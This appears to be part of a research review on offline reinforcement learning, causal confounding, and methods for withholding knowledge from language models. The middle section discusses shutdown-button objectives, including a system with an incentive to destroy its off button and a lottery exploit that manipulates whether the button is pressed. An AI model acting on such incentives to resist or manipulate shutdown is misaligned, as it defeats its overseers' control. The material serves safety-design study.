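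Earlier methods penalised the rate of the summary instead. Yang and colleagues argue that this fails at any weight. With a weight of 1 or more, z says too little about the actions, and with a lower weight it includes luck. The second half of that argument seems too strong. In the gambling example, a summary of the return has a rate of 1.234 bits and a summary of the action has a rate of 1 bit. Both predict the action perfectly, so a rate penalty already favours leaving out the luck. In longer recordings, however, a list of a player's later actions also reveals the chance events the player was reacting to. A practical encoder may learn such a list more easily than a summary of the player's own choices. (A different limit, on the bits a policy takes from its observations, bounds how far its results under one draw of chance can depart from its true average, as Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine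 prove in *Robust Predictable Control*.)

The experiments also gave mixed results. In the simplest, one slot machine paid out with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, but the recorded players used the better machine only 10% of the time. The data therefore contained equally many wins from each machine, so a policy conditioned on winning chose between them at random and averaged 0.5. Yang and colleagues' method came close to the optimum of 0.9. The rate penalty did about as well in this case, but its performance became sensitive to the penalty's weight when the two machines were more alike.

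Another experiment used a slippery grid on which the player sometimes slides sideways. When 30% of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer, the rate penalty and the new method performed similarly. At 70%, the Decision Transformer and the rate penalty were hardly better than plain imitation, while the new method still did reasonably well. On simulated robots with added noise, the new method and the rate penalty generally beat the Decision Transformer, and the new method gained most on the harder robots.

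### Clustering the recordings

ESPER, a method by Paster and colleagues, still asks for a return, but uses an average. First, one network sorts the recordings into clusters while a second learns to predict each next state from the history, the action and the cluster label. The first network is rewarded when the label helps to predict actions and penalized when it helps the second network to predict states. ESPER then estimates the average return of each cluster, and finally trains a policy on those averages. In the gambling example, the clusters would be gamblers, with an average of 1, and safe players, with an average of 4. Asking for 4 would produce the safe choice whatever the individual gambles had paid.

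They tested it on their gambling example and two games. In Connect Four, the opponent failed to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recorded players only stacked pieces there. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048, the reward was 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives each method's best average score over three training runs, and the highest possible score is 1 in each game. Conservative Q-Learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action directly.

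| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain because Paster and colleagues give a different figure in their text, an average of at most 0.2, where 0.2 corresponds to winning 60% of games. ESPER did better than either figure. On 2048, training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of the data did not improve its performance.

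ESPER's first stage uses adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg's experiments showed that an encoder trained this way can defeat its adversary while keeping the information it was meant to remove. In the gambling task, policies did worse when their cluster labels helped the second network. Paster and colleagues also warn that the results depend on training settings and on how the clusters happen to form.

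Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER does not account for chance in the rewards and that it merges different behaviours with the same average return. They give a counterexample to a version of its guarantee. A player makes two yes-or-no choices, and the clusters are "same choice twice" and "different choices". A policy that cannot see its first choice can only choose at random each time, so when the target is "same choice twice" it fails half the time, even though the game involves no chance. A policy that can see its first choice can repeat it, and Paster and colleagues' statement of the theorem includes the history.

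### When imitating success is safe

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies policies that imitate the actions in successful recordings, a common way to train language models on their own best answers. He proves that exact imitation never lowers the success rate. Any harm comes from defining success by a threshold that differs from the real goal.

His remedy, for returns between 0 and 1, is to count each recording as a success with probability equal to its return. In the gambling example, if returns are divided by 10, then 10% of gambles and 40% of safe choices count as successes. The successes then contain four safe choices for every gamble. A policy that imitates them earns 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 3.4 on average, compared with 2.5 for the recorded players. If only returns above 4 counted as successes, the policy would always gamble and earn 1 on average.

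The safe version can improve very slowly. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and players choose them equally often, imitating successes closes only 1% of the gap to the best policy. A threshold can speed this up. In Russo's example with 100 actions, 99 have an average reward of 0.5 but often produce extreme rewards, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds pick out the reliable action much faster than his faithful labels do, but very high ones favour the volatile actions and make the policy worse than that of the recorded players.

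Russo also distinguishes imitating the actions in lucky recordings from re-creating the luck, which no policy can do. This distinction disappears when each action has a fixed effect, as when a language model adds a word to a text. His main results assume exact imitation and do not consider the effects of limited data.

An opponent's mistakes can raise the return, just as luck can. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return may only show that the opponent was weak. An earlier method instead used the return against the worst possible opponent, but that return is accurate only if the game itself involves no chance.

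### When the demonstrator knew more

Luck affects the result after an action is taken, whereas a hidden cause can influence both the action and its result. For example, the guards unlocked the vault only after hearing from an informant. If a policy trained on their records unlocks the vault itself, its action is not evidence about thieves. But if the policy treats its action as one of the guards' actions, it will infer that no thief is nearby. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion.

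They illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so every recorded choice leads to a prize. A model trained on these records has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it then treats its own pick as evidence, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picked, although the true probability is one half.

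Write θ for the hidden cause, a for the action and o for what follows. After watching an expert, the correct update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

but after its own action, the model should use

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, an action set from outside the process that produced the records. The missing factor P(a | θ) represents the information about θ in an informed person's choice. When a model chooses an action without access to θ, only the action's effects can provide evidence about θ.

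Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert uses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model tries a machine and gets nothing, the probability that this machine is the best should fall from 20% to 7.7%. If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, the probability rises to 33%. Counting the choice multiplies the odds of that machine against any other by 6, and a failure only divides them by 3, so repeated failures on the same machine make the model more confident that it is the best.

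The model that made this mistake settled on the wrong machine in two of three simulated runs of twenty rounds each. With the corrected update, it mostly used the best machine by the end of all three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often the error occurs, but the reason it occurs follows from the arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues' constraint does not help here. In the records of the two boxes, every action leads to a prize, so no summary can add information about the reward once we know the action. Both conditions hold exactly, yet the predicted success rate is 100% and the real one is 50%. Their theorem excludes such cases by assuming that recorded rewards follow the same probabilities as rewards in actual use. A hidden cause breaks that assumption, and the records may contain no sign of this.

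Ortega and colleagues propose correcting this problem during training. The model chooses an action, which becomes part of the history even if it was wrong. An expert who knows the hidden cause then shows what they would have done, and the model is trained with log loss on the expert's action. The model therefore never learns to treat its own actions as if an expert had chosen them.

This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does, and recordings cannot. If the expert opened box 1 in a recording and the model opens box 2 instead, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. In another recording that begins with box 2, the prize may have been in a different place. Ortega and colleagues conclude that even a dataset with every possible sequence would not be enough without assumptions about the hidden cause, and they leave learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

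They expect the error to be small when observations soon reveal the hidden cause. But they think it can affect language models, which learn from text by people who knew things they didn't write down. After guessing that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers, a model may treat its own sentence as if someone who had seen the menu wrote it. If such output is used to train a later model, training reinforces the guess.

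They also extend the argument to goals, since choosing a goal is an action too. Treating a chosen goal as an observed outcome gives false evidence about anything hidden that affected the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues' buried treasure example involves the same mistake.

### Choosing actions while ignoring one channel

Designers may also want to cut the link between an action and another variable so that a system disregards an influence it really has, such as its influence on whether people switch it off. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* explains that a penalty may not be enough, because if the system can alter whatever delivers its reward, the altered version may no longer penalize the alteration.

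Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, write A for the action, B for the variable to ignore and C for the outcome, which has utility U(C). They compare two distributions over actions, d and d′:

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′, C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

An action drawn from a distribution d determines B. A second action, drawn from a distribution d′, then determines the outcome with B held fixed. The distribution d is optimal if no choice of d′ scores higher than d′ = d. An optimal d always exists, but it may have to choose randomly among several actions.

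Their example is a system with a shutdown button. Its utility depends on what it does and on whether anyone presses the button.

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | no | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 0 | 9 |

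An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button and get a utility of 9. With B held fixed, making 10 paperclips is at least as good as destroying the button, so the system has no incentive to destroy it. Under the only optimal distribution, the system shuts down half the time and makes 10 paperclips the other half. This scores 5 under the objective, but the real utility is always zero, because the system shuts down when nobody presses the button and makes paperclips when someone does.

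An example from the discussion of the proposal isolates the cause. The system picks 0 or 1, an opponent sees the choice and copies it, and the system gets a utility of 1 only if the two bits differ. The real utility is always zero, but picking at random scores 0.5 because the objective draws the opponent's bit from a separate choice. The system would therefore prefer picking at random to a third action that was certain to give a utility of 0.4. If a match gave −1,000 and a mismatch gave 1,001, picking at random would still score 0.5, but the real utility would be −1,000.

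In another case, the system can see a coin toss, and someone presses the button if and only if the coin lands heads. A paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 2 if it is not, and everything else is worth nothing. Making paperclips on heads and staples on tails would earn 2.5 on average. Under the objective, B comes from a separate run with its own coin, so the visible coin carries no information about B. The optimal policy always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average. The system has no influence on the button in this case, so the objective has none to prevent and only discards useful evidence. One participant thought this was the right behaviour for an objective meant to ignore the button. Others wanted a system that would notice signs of an approaching shutdown and limit any damage without trying to affect the decision.

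Armstrong (2016), in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, uses a fixed distribution for B. With e for the evidence so far, the system maximises

Σ P(b | e) E[U(C) | a, b, e]

where the sum runs over the possible values b. The probability of b does not depend on the action under consideration, but it does depend on some assumed distribution over actions. This version handles the coin well: if e includes heads, the button is certain to be pressed and the system makes a paperclip. It does no better against the opponent who copies. If the assumed distribution gives the opponent's 0 a probability of 60%, the system always picks 1 and scores 0.6, and the opponent always matches it.

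The assumed distribution may also have little relation to how the system will act. If random actions would never lead anyone to press the button, a system that assumes random actions has no reason to check whether someone has pressed it. Updating the probabilities as evidence arrives would help, but one commenter worried that the system might then modify itself to keep its earlier probabilities.

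Three years later, another commenter described a more serious flaw. Suppose the assumed probability that the button stays unpressed is 50%. The system buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning and arranges for the button to be pressed unless it wins. If the button is unpressed, the system must have won, so a prize worth 100 contributes 50 to the objective, although its real expected value is 0.0001. The system can make winning nearly certain in only one button state, because a losing ticket has to leave the button either pressed or unpressed. One state is enough for the exploit, though the commenter mistakenly thought the system could do this for both.

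Taylor and Olah's version blocks the lottery because it sets B by intervention, and setting a button to "unpressed" gives no information about the ticket. It fails on the coin for the same reason. Armstrong's version conditions on B, so B can be evidence about earlier events, including both a coin the system should take into account and a lottery it has rigged. Conditioning on an unpressed button implies that the ticket won, just as conditioning on a return of 10 implies that the gamble paid off.

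## Language models trained without part of their data

The guards' records left out the informant by accident, but developers can also leave data out on purpose so that a predictor never learns what it contains. Many want language models that can help with medicine or programming but know little about weapons. Their experiments also give evidence about whether training can separate background knowledge from everything else that log loss rewards. If it can, a model trained without data on one subject should lack knowledge of that subject and still predict the rest.

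### Filtering documents and words

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered training data to try to keep language models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used a language model to list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The stronger filter deleted every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In a weaker version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

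O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters, and tested them on questions about related but harmless facts. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where chance is 25%, so they dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they compared the probabilities the models gave to each answer without showing the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test and showed no noticeable loss of general knowledge.

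The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. Further training can usually undo safeguards added to a finished model within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the subject. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, however, the filtered models used it well. They kept their general ability to read about biology and took the particular facts from the input, which is a weakness in a safeguard but close to what the bottleneck designs need.

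O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about the subject, expecting these to suppress the knowledge further, but scores often rose. They suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

A filter that removes whole documents deletes harmless text along with the text it targets, and it can miss a stray sentence. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned basic French from short quotations in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version, the model received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them.

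The largest model trained with placeholders predicted medical text so badly that an ordinary model could match it with 1/7,000 of the training computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both gaps grew with model size. Some of the high loss on medical text follows automatically from never rewarding a model for predicting medical words, so Rathi and Radford also tested the models on exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and about as well as unfiltered models on other subjects, including biology.

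### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Filters depend on labels, so a model can still learn from unwanted data that the labels miss. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead controls which parameters each example can change. Examples about an unwanted subject train a reserved part of the network, and the developers delete that part afterwards.

In the method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), examples labelled as unwanted pass through the whole network but update only the reserved parameters. Examples labelled as wanted pass through with those parameters switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled examples update all parameters. The 2024 version of the method blocked the learning signal at the network's activations, which disturbed the updates of other parameters and still let some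 unwanted updates through. The new version computes all updates normally, then discards updates to parameters that the example should not change.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model of 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. In each layer they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads (the parts that pass information between words) and 64 of 2,048 other units for Spanish. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of the second token count to the first leakage, and here it is 0.7%. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100%, because the model would learn from all of it.

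This is probably because, once the reserved part has learned Spanish from labelled examples, unlabelled Spanish text mostly updates that part too. The sizes of the updates are consistent with this explanation. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are very small.

A model with 254 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia, learned less biology this way than when a filter removed biology articles, or even when the filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Its general knowledge suffered about as much as if it had been trained with 5% less computation. The model needed further training on 92 million tokens of biology text to predict biology as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, the same number as after the stricter filter. A model whose biology knowledge was removed after training, by a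 standard method, needed 13 million.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave each of several subjects its own small module, which developers can switch on or off for different users. They scored each model by the fraction of a full training run that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. On children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines scored 0.65 on them, and a model with the relevant module switched off scored 0.61. So a model with no training on a topic may still predict texts about it rather well, because most of the improvement during training comes from learning general language. Larger models gain more of their improvement from the subject itself, so removing that subject affects them more.

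Roland and colleagues also trained models with 800 million parameters on ordinary text plus virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With complete labels, the modules matched models trained separately on filtered data, with a fifth of the total training compute. When only half the data had labels, the score on removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. The modules worked even though texts on these four subjects also updated the shared parameters half the time.

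The modules' results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one run each. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied gradient routing to models of 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. By comparison, Cloud and colleagues' reinforcement-learning test used a network of 273,000 parameters on a five-by-five grid. The main limit still applies to larger models. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that if the unwanted ability overlaps heavily with wanted ones, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly.

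### Keeping facts in a database

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, separate knowledge by kind instead of by subject. Their models keep common knowledge in their parameters and fetch specific facts from a database. Common knowledge, such as that Napoleon had a mother and was born somewhere, helps with texts about anyone, while his date of birth helps with very few texts.

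GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents, and a smaller model learned from these to mark the rest of a Wikipedia corpus of about 3 billion tokens. The facts became 54.6 million database entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. Before each marked fact, the training text contains a query followed by the value. The model is trained to write the query but not to predict the returned value. In use, the model writes a query, a program inserts the closest match from the database, and the model continues writing.

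The table gives results, in per cent, for models with and without the database. The first test checks the facts in short biographies that the model writes. In the second, the model completes a sentence that is missing a fact.

| Model | Correct facts in biographies | Missing fact supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 176 million parameters, standard | 10.1 | 46.3 |
| 176 million parameters, database | 30.6 | 54.1 |
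| 382 million parameters, standard | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| 382 million parameters, database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The small models with a database came close to Llama 2, which has about 18 times as many parameters as the larger of them, although Llama 2 was trained on more than Wikipedia. Scores on five tests of general language understanding stayed about the same. Developers can make a model forget a fact just by deleting its database entry, and on a standard test of forgetting this left other knowledge intact.

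During training, the values come from the text the model has to predict, like the codes that revealed the target in earlier experiments. They do less harm than those codes because the database can supply the same value when the model is used, if it contains the fact and the model's query is correct. When Zhao and colleagues ran the real queries on new text instead of assuming perfect ones, the models with a database still predicted better than the standard models.

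Leaving a value out of the loss discourages a model from memorising it but doesn't prevent it from doing so. The same fact may appear elsewhere in words that the marking program missed, and those words still count towards the loss. Rathi and Radford also raise the concern that a model may form useful representations of words it reads even if it never has to predict them.

### Inferring what is missing

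Deleting every mention of a fact may also leave evidence for it in the training data. The vault's records never mentioned the diamond, but the glimpses alone were evidence about it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi et al., 2024) tested whether language models can infer a fact from clues scattered across many training examples and then state it.

In one task, they trained GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". Every distance was at least about 2,000 kilometres, so no single example was enough to identify a place. They then asked the model which city each place was, without giving any distances in the prompt. The table gives the main results for all five tasks.

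| Hidden fact | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which city a code name stands for | Distances to known cities | GPT-3.5 named the city 56% of the time |
| Whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time | Single tosses | The answers of 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models leaned the right way |
| A function such as x + 14 | Single inputs and outputs | GPT-3.5 could define most simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
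| The values of binary variables | Whether sums of several variables were odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the right value an average probability of 80% |
| Which two of five functions produced the data | Inputs and outputs without function names | GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than chance |

The coin task shows how weak the individual clues can be. A toss of the 80% coin provides an average of only 0.037 bits of evidence against 70%, and Treutlein and colleagues calculate that telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Models trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did, but the models did not reliably tell the coins apart in absolute terms.

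The models did worse with up to 200 examples in the prompt than when trained on the examples, although they were not allowed to reason in writing. This suggests that the trained models made the inference during training rather than by recalling examples when asked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

Later experiments extended the finding to behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work by Betley and colleagues in which models trained only to choose risky options could describe themselves as risk-takers. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that language models can also use facts stated in earlier training to make inferences about later examples of behaviour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are well behind the strongest models of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about what current models would miss.

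Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous facts from ordinary data. The training sets in their experiments contained little except clues, while a real corpus mixes clues with irrelevant documents. Their view is consistent with the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. A keyword filter also removes much of the evidence surrounding a dangerous fact, and a laboratory detail may leave few traces in other documents, whereas a city's position can be inferred from a handful of distances. Christiano doubted that designers could hide facts about people, because such facts may leave traces in nearly everything people write.

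### Models that stop at a date

Another way to withhold facts is to train a model only on text written before some date, using the dates as labels. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931.

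Later knowledge gets in through archives of scanned books, which carry library stamps, catalogue numbers and notes by modern editors. It can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions, because they usually take example answers from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues accepted only answers made of words from an old source text, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them for modern knowledge.

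They measured leakage with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The first measure is the model's loss on a description of the event and its year, in bits per byte of text:

(loss in nats) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokenizers comparable. The historical models' loss rose for events after their cutoffs, while the loss of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed fairly flat. A rise does not show that a model knows of no later events, and part of it may come from unfamiliar vocabulary. The second measure is whether the model can explain an event and give its year, so correct answers about later events indicate a leak.

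The model talkie showed leakage on this kind of test. Luo and colleagues report that it correctly identified the American president of 1936. A single correct answer could be a good guess, since Franklin Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930, so a reliable measurement needs questions about many events.

The cutoff also affects general ability. The table shows percentage accuracy on two sets of school science questions (ARC) and a test of choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag). Random guessing scores about 25%.

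| Model | Latest text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, 7.24 billion parameters | 1913 | 43.3 | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| talkie, 13 billion | 1930 | 55.8 | 35.6 | 49.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.55 billion | 2019 | 50.8 | 28.2 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2025 | 77.4 | 51.6 | 65.9 |

These differences have several causes. The historical text contains scanning errors, the tests use modern language, and the models differ in size. A more fundamental problem is that a cutoff date does not separate general knowledge from knowledge of events. A 1913 cutoff excludes the First World War, but also most of modern physics and genetics.

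A language model trained on text about the years used to test it may have memorized the outcomes. Suppose a model predicts whether a share will rise with 55% accuracy but has memorized the answer in a tenth of the test cases. It will score 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 55% = 59.5%, and the extra 4.5 percentage points will disappear on new cases. Recent training cutoffs avoid much of this problem, and financial researchers use them to check forecasts.

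In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict the next day's share returns from financial news. They compared models trained only on text available at the time with ordinary models. Both gave similar ratios of return to risk, so they judged the bias from later knowledge to be modest. They add that this depends on the model and the task, because the statistical model that turns the text into a forecast can compensate for a language model's weaker understanding of the text. The result may not apply to questions about famous events, which a model is more likely to have memorized than the price of one share on one day.

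If a date-limited model scores lower, the cause could be less leakage or weaker language ability. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats such a model's accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what one can forecast without leakage. *DatedGPT* (2026) takes the same approach, with a separate model for each yearly cutoff.

### When the text contradicts the model

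Withholding facts from a model during training is useful only if the model will then use the facts given in its input. A database helps little if the model answers from memory instead, and *Learning the prior* relies on a network that answers from the background text even where the text is wrong. Researchers test whether models do this by giving them passages that contradict what they have learned.

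Models usually follow a passage that contradicts what they have learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), when a single passage contradicted a fact and nothing prompted the model to recall what it had learned, four of five models followed the passage in at least 94% of cases. The model's prior certainty about the fact made little difference. The paper also cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues on six models, in which adding even an unrelated text made models abandon a correct answer in over 60% of cases.

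*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on professional questions in psychology, economics and health. The study kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, and used another model to write a plausible document supporting a wrong answer. The tested models adopted the wrong answer in most cases. They resisted most on an older benchmark, FaithEval, whose documents make openly false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept to their own knowledge more often than Gemini and two models with public weights.

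Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict, and those that did were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The psychology documents misled the models most and drew the fewest warnings. Gemini and the two public models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer. So a model that follows a document may still have the knowledge that contradicts it, and a user who sees only the answer may not learn about the conflict.

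*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text changed models' answers least for facts that change over time or are disputed. Whether a fact was of this kind predicted resistance to the text better than how well known it was. Training data contain several versions of such facts, which may be why one more version has less effect. This is a problem for designs that keep facts outside the model, because changing facts have the greatest need for a current source.
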